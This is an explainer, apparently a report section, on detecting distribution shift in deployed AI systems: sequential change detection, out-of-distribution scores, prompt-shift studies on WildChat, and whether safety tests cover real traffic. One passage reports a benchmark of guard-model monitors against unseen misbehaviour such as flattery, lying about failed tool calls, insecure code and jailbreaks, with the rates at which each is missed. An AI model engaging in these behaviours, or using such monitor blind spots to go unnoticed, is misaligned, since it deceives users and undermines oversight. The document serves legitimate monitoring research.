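The guarantee assumes that the order of unchanged inputs carries no information. Neighbouring frames from a taxiing run look alike, which would violate this assumption, so Luo and colleagues took one image from each run. For the same reason, a chatbot operator shouldn't treat 20 messages from one conversation as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

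### Detecting a change that comes late

A single bet works poorly if the change comes after a long quiet period. A gambler who stakes a fifth of the money on each of 1,000 coin tosses will typically have about a billionth of the original £1 left. The gambler must win back those losses before the alarm can sound, so it will take about 1,240 guesses after the change instead of 229.

Change-point detection solves this by starting a new £1 bet at every input. The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the money from all the bets, and the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method follows the most successful one. Because new bets keep starting, a false alarm will eventually occur. Statisticians therefore measure these detectors by their average run length (the average number of inputs before a false alarm) and their detection delay (the number of inputs between a real change and the alarm).

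Classical CUSUM requires the operator to specify the distributions before and after the change. Suppose the homework company wants to detect a rise in medical conversations from 1% to 3%. A medical conversation is three times as likely after the rise as before it, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to a running score. Any other conversation is slightly less likely after the rise, so it subtracts 0.02. The score never falls below zero. Setting the alarm threshold at 9.21, which is ln 10,000, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 conversations. Nine medical conversations close together would trigger the alarm, and detecting a real rise to 3% would take roughly 700 conversations.

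The company would rarely know the new share in advance. *E-detectors* (2022) generalises both methods to cases where the operator can't specify the distributions exactly, and it still guarantees the average run length.

Confidence sequences estimate how large the monitored quantity is now. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance, whereas a 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The operator can therefore check the estimate at any time. The company could follow the share of medical conversations and raise an alarm once the whole interval lay above an agreed limit. According to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), these intervals narrow almost as fast as ordinary ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas apply them to a model's error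 rate, which requires knowing the correct answers for at least some inputs.

### Sequential monitoring of language models

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes the same approach for chatbots. The operator records each prompt, the response and any feedback, and reduces them to a score, *Z*, such as a measure of reliability or safety. A detection statistic *W* combines the scores so far, and the alarm time is

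τ = the first *t* at which *W*(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₜ) > *b*

where the operator chooses *b* to limit false alarms. CUSUM is one choice of *W*. An alarm might lead the operator to call in human reviewers, switch to a fallback or suspend a feature.

Xie's paper, a discussion article without experiments, points out that users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, so the inputs aren't independent and guarantees that assume independence may fail. A change in the score may also come from a model update or a new search tool rather than the users. Text can cause problems even in a one-off test. *ASK-NN* (2026) reports that the original version of its test could miss its intended false-alarm rate on real text embeddings and needed careful calibration. An operator can check for this problem by running a test on two random halves of the same old data.

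The operator must also choose a score before knowing what will change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids fixing the score in advance. It uses the inputs so far to estimate what has changed, then bets on that estimate before seeing the next input. In one version, a language model generates yes-or-no questions, and the monitor compares the answers for new inputs with those for a calibration set of older ones. The guarantee on average run length is exact only as the calibration set grows very large, but 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in the paper's experiments.

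They tested it on restaurant reviews, raising the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The language-model version was the fastest of the practical methods and soon began checking whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. It easily outperformed a fixed monitor that used sample texts about ambiance to define the direction of change. Even an operator who knows what to look for may have trouble expressing it as a direction in embedding space.

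Zhou and colleagues also monitored an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, using the drafts and doctors' edits from 60 days before and after a known model update. Here, monitors based on embeddings, alone or combined with the language-model version, detected the change soonest, because the update had changed the notes' whole structure. But the hospital's AI team found the language model's questions more useful, because they showed that doctors were now restructuring drafts and deleting unnecessary text less often. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a question may describe something that only accompanies the real cause, so an expert still has to investigate.

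## Scoring single inputs as unfamiliar: from image classifiers to language models

Tests on a whole stream need many inputs before they can raise an alarm, which is too late for the first parent who asks the homework assistant how much paracetamol to give a child. The company needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to catch that question by scoring how unfamiliar each input is as it arrives. If the score passes a threshold, the system can refuse to answer or refer the user to a person.

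### Four common scores

Researchers developed most of these scores for image classifiers. For each possible label, such a classifier computes a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the classifier's top answer:

MSP(*x*) = max *p*(*y* = *c* | *x*), over all labels *c*

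A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues note that this score remains competitive with much more elaborate ones.

Softmax keeps the differences between logits but loses their overall level. If a classifier of cats and dogs computes logits of 10 and 8 for one picture and 2 and 0 for another, its top probability is 88% for both. The energy score preserves the level:

*E*(*x*) = −ln(e^*f*₁ + … + e^*f*ₖ)

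The first picture has an energy of −10.1 and the second −2.1. Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input, so the second picture looks more suspicious.

The other two scores use an embedding *z* of the input, often taken from the classifier's last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far *z* lies from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much familiar inputs vary in each direction:

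*D*² = min (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c), over all labels *c*

Here *μ*_c is the average embedding of class *c*, and *V* is the covariance matrix, which describes how the embedding's numbers vary together. Suppose an embedding has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Moving 5 units from the centre adds 25 to *D*² along the first but only 1 along the second.

The nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the familiar data. It is the distance from *z* to the *k*-th closest embedding in the reference data:

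*d*ₖ = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

The operator has to store the reference embeddings and choose *k*.

### A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs

To set a threshold, researchers usually score familiar inputs that they kept out of the detector's training and choose the value that accepts 95% of them. With 1,000 such inputs, the threshold rejects the 50 that look least familiar. They then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold, often written FPR95. Another common measure, AUROC, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%.

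If a detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, a service that receives a million of them a day will get 50,000 false alarms a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 52 people working eight-hour shifts. If the service also receives 1,000 unfamiliar inputs a day and the detector catches every one, only about 1 alarm in 51 will be real. Cutting false alarms to 100 a day would require a threshold that accepts 99.99% of familiar inputs, which would also let more unfamiliar ones through.

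Real detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs even at 95%. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object. Scores based on logits, including MSP and energy, wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. They also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right 96% of the time on familiar data, but the uncertainty scores accepted more than 92% of examples from each of two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, uses the same task with different sentences, so accepting its examples might do little harm.

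### Why likelihood misleads

A more direct approach is to train a generative model to estimate *p*(*x*), the probability density of familiar inputs, and flag any input whose density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that can calculate an image's density exactly, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

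The model assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of photograph it had trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density about 2^3,300 times as high. A detector that flagged low densities would therefore have flagged the CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers.

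Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Pixels in the two datasets have roughly the same average values, but they vary less in SVHN's images of house numbers, so a density that peaks near the average assigns those images higher likelihood. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour scored highest.

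The most likely input can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Nobody would expect to see it, because far more sequences have about 600 heads. Similarly, a plain grey square can have a higher density than every photograph in the collection yet resemble none of them.

Li and colleagues add that even a perfect density estimate measures the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on the ratio *p*(*x* | unfamiliar) / *p*(*x* | familiar), and a density model supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate density model gives −2 and 2 the same score. But if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while −2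 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar.

Generative models can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues cite other researchers who got better results by changing how the models were trained or by using a different score.

### When no detector can succeed

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether any method trained only on familiar inputs can reliably detect unfamiliar ones. It calls the problem learnable if some procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector. The same procedure must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

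They prove that this is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap and the available detectors include one that accepts everything familiar and one that rejects everything unfamiliar. For example, a pupil and a parent might both ask how much iron a teenager needs. Whether a detector should accept the question depends on how often parents ask it, and a training set of pupils' questions contains no information about that.

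Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector comes from a family of limited complexity, as most neural networks do, no procedure works for every case. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show whether a gap contains familiar kinds of input that haven't come up yet or something new. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for detectors judged by AUROC.

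Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection becomes possible if unfamiliar inputs always stay at least a fixed distance from familiar ones, or if the two don't overlap and the density of either changes smoothly enough. But it may be impossible to say in advance how many examples the detector will need, unless the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size.

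Detection can still succeed in particular cases, although these theorems rule out a guarantee for all of them. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A homework company therefore has to decide which unfamiliar questions it most needs to catch, and test its detector on those.

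### The wrong question, and the case for narrow systems

Li and colleagues argue that many scores measure a classifier's uncertainty instead of the input's unfamiliarity, a criticism that applies to MSP and energy. They also criticise scores based on a classifier's features (its internal numbers), such as the Mahalanobis distance, because an unfamiliar input can produce ordinary features.

In one experiment, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. Using the Mahalanobis distance to flag the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing. The opposite error occurs with ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. The classifier's output is uncertain because several labels could apply, so the photographs look unfamiliar although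 they come from the original collection.

The usual remedies have limits too. Developers can add an "anything else" class, but Li and colleagues found that this works only if the class's training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that later arrive. Larger models trained on more data do better, but even a classifier trained on examples of both could not fully separate ImageNet from a similar collection of new objects using the largest tested model's features.

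The case for keeping such detectors is that even an imperfect one can help a narrow system. Hodge and colleagues treat detection as one monitor supporting a safety case, alongside a plan for what the system does after an alert. In that role, it can be useful without recognising every novelty. Chen and Wang (2025) offer some support in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a thesis supervised at Volvo Cars. They found that in simulated streets, an object detector's performance tended to fall as an image's features moved further from those of the training images. They did not test the monitor on real roads.

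*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives stronger evidence for monitoring, but also supports Li and colleagues' criticism. Its monitor predicts when an object detector will miss a person by comparing the detector's internal features with those of a separate vision model. When the monitor rejected suspicious images, the share of people found in the remaining ones rose from 64.3% to 84.5%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. For this task, predicting the detector's errors worked much better than using standard OOD scores to measure unfamiliarity.

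### Adapting the scores to text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) rather than to a short list of labels. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each choice of token as a classification and uses out-of-distribution scores to find invented content in a model's reasoning. Another score, perplexity, measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average, according to the model. A text would have a perplexity of 20 if the model gave each of its tokens a probability of 1 in 20.

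Such scores work much better when the new text is very different from the training text. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested them on a summarisation model trained on BBC news articles. A Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 2% of Reddit posts as familiar, but 92% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The perplexity of the model's summaries did worse than guessing on those news articles, with an AUROC of 42%.

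One reason is that detectors often average the embeddings of all the tokens in a text. Suppose each familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one at (1, −1) and one at (−1, 1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can separate them. Hofmann and colleagues' method learns to give some tokens more weight. It reduced the share of unfamiliar texts wrongly accepted from 27.8% to 4.7% for summarisation, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% for English-to-French translation.

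*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbot safety. Its detector learns from about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags prompts that lie unusually far from them in embedding space. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive messages in one test set, it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts, compared with 75% for the best existing method. These error rates are also called FPR@95, but they aren't comparable with the figures above because the 95% here is the share of harmful inputs caught, not the share of familiar inputs accepted.

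The result may also overstate how well the detector works. The offensive messages were tweets and the harmless prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant, so the detector may have separated them partly by style. On a harder test, which uses harmless prompts that look harmful, Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer wrongly flagged prompts than with traditional methods.

Researchers also disagree about which embeddings to use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that further training on familiar data can improve detection. Ganguly and colleagues instead use general-purpose embeddings. They argue that task-specific training can break up clusters of similar texts, leaving gaps where unfamiliar inputs can go undetected.

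### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Many chatbot developers use a guard model, a classifier that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether adding an OOD score helps guard models catch kinds of misbehaviour missing from their training data. They trained guard models on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour excluded from it, including extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about failed software calls. They combined the two scores in a weighted sum, choosing the weight without looking at the seven excluded kinds.

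One guard model caught 39% of the misbehaviour on average, at a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the average to 45%. The share caught rose from 46% to 65% for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), but only from 0% to 2% for insecure code.

The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance score's reference data, the combined monitor flagged 7.6% and still caught as much misbehaviour as before.

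### Unfamiliar to the model or untested by the assessors

Feng and colleagues had to train their own monitors because they couldn't easily find failures that were new to existing monitors. They acknowledge that their test conversations still fell within the range of text that the underlying language models first trained on.

A score that measures distance from a model's training data is seriously limited as a check on whether a safety assessment still applies, because the training data may cover different inputs from the assessment. If a model was trained on much of the web, its training data includes many pages about ibuprofen, so the score will not flag a parent's question about the maximum dose, even though the homework company's testers never asked about medicines. The score may also flag a pupil's badly misspelt question about fractions, even though the testers covered fractions thoroughly.

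The company could instead measure how far each new question lies from the 5,000 questions in its safety assessment. The ibuprofen question would probably stand out, but many ordinary messages might too, because testers tend to write complete, tidy questions and pupils type things like "but why tho". If the company set its threshold to accept 95% of the testers' questions, it could easily flag far more than 5% of real messages.

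A short embedding distance between an input and a question in the assessment doesn't guarantee coverage either. The chemistry part of the assessment might include "How does paracetamol work?", and its embedding could be close to that of "how much paracetamol can my six-year-old have?" A good answer to the first question is little evidence that the assistant will get the dose right.

Reducing false alarms can make this worse. If the company added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to its reference data, as Feng and colleagues did, most alarms about Swahili might stop, even though the assessors would have checked the assistant's Swahili on only those 20 conversations.

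## A year of prompts to a public chatbot: what should today's inputs be compared with?

The shifts a monitor detects depend on the reference distribution its operator has chosen. For the homework assistant, this could be the model's training data, the testers' questions, the first month's traffic or last month's. A public record of chatbot use shows that real prompts differ a great deal between periods, users and places. From April 2023 to May 2024, the WildChat project collected about a million conversations by giving people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their chats released. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used these conversations and a method they call LENS to measure how prompts shifted and whether models trained on one set of prompts did worse on another.

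### How the LENS study worked

Seegmiller and Preum started from a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations and kept the first prompt and reply of 479,000 conversations classified as English. They then divided the prompts in three ways:

- By time, into 12 equal batches in date order, which they call months.
- By user, treating each IP address as one person. They grouped people by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, which gave eight groups with enough data.
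- By place, into nine regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

Each comparison paired training prompts from one period, user group or region with test prompts from another. Of the 192 comparisons, 64 were between periods, 56 between user groups and 72 between regions. The researchers fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, using the OpenAI models' replies as the target answers, which produced 81 fine-tuned models.

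Each of these models was compared with one trained on the same number of prompts, all from the same source as the test prompts. For example, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and one trained on prompts from California both answered 100 new Californian prompts. GPT-4o then judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

### MAUVE and the Δ-score

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, devised a measure for comparing machine-written text with human text, but it works on any two collections. It first turns every text into an embedding, groups all the embeddings into clusters, and calculates what share of each collection falls in each cluster. If *P* stands for the old shares and *Q* for the new ones, it then mixes the two in varying proportions:

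*R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, for λ between 0 and 1

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far each collection is from the mixture. For the old one it is

KL(*P*|*R*) = the sum over all clusters of *P* ln(*P*/*R*)

which is 0 if the shares are identical. Comparing *P* with *Q* directly could give an infinite result, because some clusters may contain texts from only one collection. Each value of λ gives a point with coordinates e^(−*c* KL(*Q*|*R*)) and e^(−*c* KL(*P*|*R*)), where *c* is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. It is 1 if the shares match exactly and approaches 0 as the overlap disappears.

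MAUVE responds weakly to a small new use. Suppose medical questions rise from 1% to 10% of the homework assistant's traffic, occupy their own clusters, and leave the mix of other questions unchanged. With *c* set at 5, this lowers MAUVE only from 1 to about 0.97. According to *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), small samples also tend to lower the score, making two collections look more different than they are, while using few clusters makes them look more alike.

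The Δ-score measures how typical the new texts are of the old collection. Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, introduced it under another name. They define the depth of a text *x* in a collection *P* as

*D*(*x*, *P*) = 2 − the average distance from *x* to the texts in *P*

so a typical text has a high depth and an outlier a low one. The Δ-score is the probability that a random new text is at least as deep in the old collection as a random old text. It is 0.5 if nothing has changed, and a lower score means more shift.

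This score can also miss small changes. If 1% of new prompts are less typical than every old prompt, and the rest are unchanged, the Δ-score falls from 0.5 to 0.495. In the LENS study, scores for random splits of the data had a standard deviation of 0.01, so a drop this small would be hard to tell apart from random variation. If traffic narrowed to the most typical schoolwork questions, the score would rise above 0.5.

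### What the study found

The table shows averages over the three base models. "Lost" is how often the model trained on different prompts did worse than the comparison model.

| | MAUVE | Δ-score | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Between user groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Between places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random splits | 0.96 | 0.50 | | | |

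As the gap between the training months and the test month grew, prompts shifted further and models tended to lose more often. Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs of prompts for each type of comparison. Later prompts tended to be longer and include more formatting instructions. People who sent many prompts often reused a template, which suggests they had built the chatbot into their work.

By both measures, user groups differed less than time periods did, yet the loss rate between user groups was twice as high. This doesn't show that the size of a shift is a poor guide to the damage, because the two loss rates aren't comparable. The comparison models for the time tests were trained on data from earlier months as well as the test month.

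In a test on month 5, for example, one model has trained on months 0 to 2 and the comparison model on months 0 to 5. Only about a sixth of the comparison model's training prompts come from month 5, and half come from the same three months as the other model's. Two models trained on such similar data should get similar scores. If they were equally good and tied 16% of the time, each would win 42% of the time, which isn't far from the actual 44% and 37%. In the tests on user groups and places, by contrast, all of the comparison model's training prompts come from the group or region being tested. The low loss rate over time is therefore weak evidence that a year of change does little damage.

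Comparing user groups with places is fairer, because the two sets of tests had the same design. Prompts differed far more between places (a MAUVE of 0.05) than between user groups (0.61), but the loss rates were almost identical. Similarly, prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, equal to the average over time, yet the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts.

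So ranking the shifts by size again did not rank them by damage, although loss rates near 90% leave little room for differences to show. Loss rates also measure only how often a model lost, not how much worse its answers were. Within the user-group and place comparisons, larger shifts often came with higher loss rates. MAUVE may therefore help an operator rank changes of one type, but an alarm threshold chosen for changes over time could be badly wrong for an influx of new users.

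### How far the result applies

A win rate of 2% is surprisingly low for models that differ only in which 10,000 prompts they trained on. Templates may explain part of it. The researchers kept test prompts out of the training data, but prompts made from the same template can be nearly identical, so the comparison model may have trained on close copies of the test prompts. Language may have contributed to the differences between places, since the "English" prompts from Paris include at least one in French.

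The study covers one free service and small, lightly fine-tuned models. GPT-4o judged the answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and detail, so a lost comparison doesn't mean an answer was wrong, let alone dangerous. The missing toxic conversations are among those a safety monitor would most need to notice.

OpenAI has measured misbehaviour in larger models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared their rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. Although the prompts were two to three years old, the estimates were typically within a factor of three of the real rates. A companion paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat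 and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations.

They also tested GPT-5.4 on prompts from an earlier model's traffic and from its own. No category's misbehaviour rate differed between the two sets by more than a factor of about 2.5, so old prompts were a tolerable guide to ordinary chat. But for the six categories most relevant to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains very little agentic use.

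### Training data, launch traffic or a moving window

The LENS study used each model's fine-tuning data as the reference. This makes sense for a small model with a known, narrow training set, but a large model has also learned from much of the web. Perplexity scores hardly distinguished shifted prompts from random splits, and Seegmiller and Preum suspect the models' vast earlier training was the reason. Another drawback, discussed above, is that training data may include topics the assessors never tested.

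Traffic from the first weeks after launch shows how people actually use the chatbot, and because it stays fixed, small changes eventually add up to a large difference from it. But early users may differ from later ones, as they did in WildChat. Harmless changes also add up, so after a year or two the alarm may sound constantly. And if parents were already asking about medicines in the first week, a comparison with launch traffic would not flag those questions.

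A moving window, such as the previous month, adapts to harmless change and can still catch a sudden jump, but it has the most trouble with slow changes. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes abrupt drift from three other types. In incremental drift the distribution changes smoothly, in gradual drift inputs come from both the old and the new distribution for a while, and in recurring drift an old distribution returns, for example with the seasons.

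Suppose medical questions start at 1% of the homework assistant's traffic and their share grows by 10% each month. The company counts every conversation, so there is no sampling error, and raises an alarm if any topic's share rises by 20% or more from one month to the next. After two years the share is 9.8% (1% × 1.1²⁴), but the alarm has never sounded because each monthly rise was only 10%.

If the company measured the same 20% limit against the launch month, the alarm would sound after two months, when the share of medical questions reached 1.21%. It would also sound every exam season because of revision questions. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would avoid the exam-season alarms and still show a threefold rise in medical questions, but the company would have to wait a year for its first comparison.

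*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows detect sudden changes better but may miss gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid ones. An algorithm called ADWIN adjusts the window's length automatically. According to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), the window grows while the data stay stable and shrinks when an older and a newer part of it have clearly different averages. A slow rise should eventually trigger an alarm, but the algorithm then discards the older data, so the company would need a separate record of how far the share has moved since launch.

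Another remedy is CUSUM, the running score described earlier. Factories use it mainly to detect gradual shifts (Maghsoodloo, 2013, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*). When CUSUM is designed to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, the score tends to climb once the share passes about 1.8%. A share that grows by a tenth each month passes that level in the seventh month. But this works only if the company keeps 1% as the baseline. If it resets the baseline to last month's share, CUSUM has the same weakness as the moving window.

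The best window also depends on its purpose. Williams and colleagues wanted to predict how a new model would behave after release, and say the best period to sample was "not obvious". A long period covers more kinds of use and averages out seasonal changes, but recent conversations are probably more like the ones the new model will receive. The team chose a long period and later concluded that recent data might have been better. By contrast, an operator checking whether an old assessment still applies needs a reference that stays fixed as the traffic changes.

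### Why safety tests never match real traffic

A two-sample test against the assessment's own test questions, which seem the natural fixed reference, would find a difference on launch day and every day afterwards. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify full transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each of six sets of safety and capability tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It would be right about 97% of the time on an equal mix of the two. A domain classifier that accurate would need only ten held-out transcripts to detect the difference 97% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

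Much of this difference is deliberate. If one message in 100,000 asks how to make a poison, a random sample of 5,000 messages has only a 5% chance of including such a request, so testers have to write their own. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes traditional tests as better for rare but severe risks. The paper's newer method replays recent conversations using a candidate model, so the test prompts are realistic. But in OpenAI's experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

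A test for equality checks whether each kind of input is as common in the traffic as in the assessment. For safety, it matters more whether the assessment covered each kind of input that appears in the traffic. Poison requests can make up a fifth of the test questions and almost none of the traffic without weakening the assessment's evidence.

### Measuring the distance to the nearest tested question

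The embedding distance from a message to its nearest tested question can flag single messages, as described earlier. It can also give an estimate of coverage for all traffic. The operator chooses a radius *r* and calculates

coverage = the share of messages with a tested question within distance *r*

Suppose *r* is 0.2 and four messages lie 0.05, 0.11, 0.17 and 0.46 from their nearest tested questions. Three are within *r*, so coverage is 75%. Many more ordinary fraction questions would keep this figure steady or raise it. Ten questions about insulin would barely lower it on a busy day, but if nothing similar had been tested, all ten would go on the list of uncovered messages on the first day, because the method doesn't depend on a change in the inputs.

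Research on image generators offers a version without a fixed radius. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) measure the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby. We can adapt their formula by replacing real images with messages and generated images with tested questions. Each message then has a circle around it that just reaches its *k*-th nearest fellow message, and the message is covered if a tested question lies inside the circle.

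The circles adjust to how crowded each region is, so frequency affects the score again. With *k* = 5 and equally large collections from the same distribution, the expected coverage is about 97%. If the company compared 5,000 tested questions with 100,000 messages from the same distribution, the circles would be smaller and the expected coverage would be only 22%. Sampling 5,000 of the messages would correct that. But if questions about fractions made up 3% of the test and 30% of the messages, only about 38% of the messages about fractions would count as covered, even though the test included 150 questions on the subject. A fixed radius avoids this problem.

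Somebody still has to choose the radius. Assessors could take pairs of questions at different distances and judge whether a good answer to one is evidence that the system would answer the other well. The two paracetamol questions discussed earlier suggest that questions about medicines need a much smaller radius than questions about history, and perhaps a separate test of meaning.

The number of tested questions nearby matters too. As with Waymo's closed lanes, a handful of successes is weak evidence that failures are rare.

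The assessors must also have checked for the relevant failure. If a chemistry teacher marked an answer about ibuprofen only for its chemistry, the mark provides no evidence about doses, even if a parent asks a very similar question. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) finds a similar gap in WildBench, a test built from more than a million real chatbot conversations. WildBench includes conversations of up to five turns but scores only a single response.

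A collection of real prompts can also cover some topics poorly. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) breaks a model's internal activity into concepts and measures how well a dataset covers each one. In a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, step-by-step mathematics was among the best-covered concepts, and refusing inappropriate requests was among the worst covered.

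Frequency becomes important again when the operator estimates the overall failure rate. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

failure rate = the sum over all cells of (share of use × failure rate in that cell)

Monitoring traffic gives the first number in each product, and testing gives the second. Dong and colleagues developed the method for image classifiers, and concede that collected data often doesn't represent real use, because developers tend to balance their training data across categories. With complex inputs there are also far more cells than observations, so many cells are empty. The researchers decide the right answer in those cells by a vote among the model's own predictions, which would be risky for judging medical advice.

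Dividing the homework assistant's traffic into two large cells, schoolwork and medical questions, is enough to show the effect. The error rate on schoolwork is 1%, and the rate on medical questions is unknown, so it could be anything from 0% to 100%. When medical questions make up 1% of traffic, the overall error rate lies between 0.99% and 1.99%. If their share grows by 10% a month, after two years the overall rate lies between 0.9% and 10.8%. The company would have to test the assistant's answers to medical questions to narrow that range, because counting the questions more accurately would hardly help.

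## Hospital prediction models: telling harmful change from harmless change without answers to check against

When a hospital model predicts that a patient will become seriously ill, staff have to wait to find out whether it was right, whereas a pharmacist can check the homework assistant's medical answers the same day. During that wait, the kinds of patients may change. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

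### The sepsis alert at Michigan

The model came from Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 on the chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Michigan set the alert threshold at 6, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues attribute a burst of false alerts to the pandemic. They write that it changed the mix of patients at the hospital and, with it, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's AI committee, whose chair co-wrote the paper, therefore withdrew the model.

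Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, say the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses reported that there were too many. Neither paper nor the university's own account mentions a statistical monitor.

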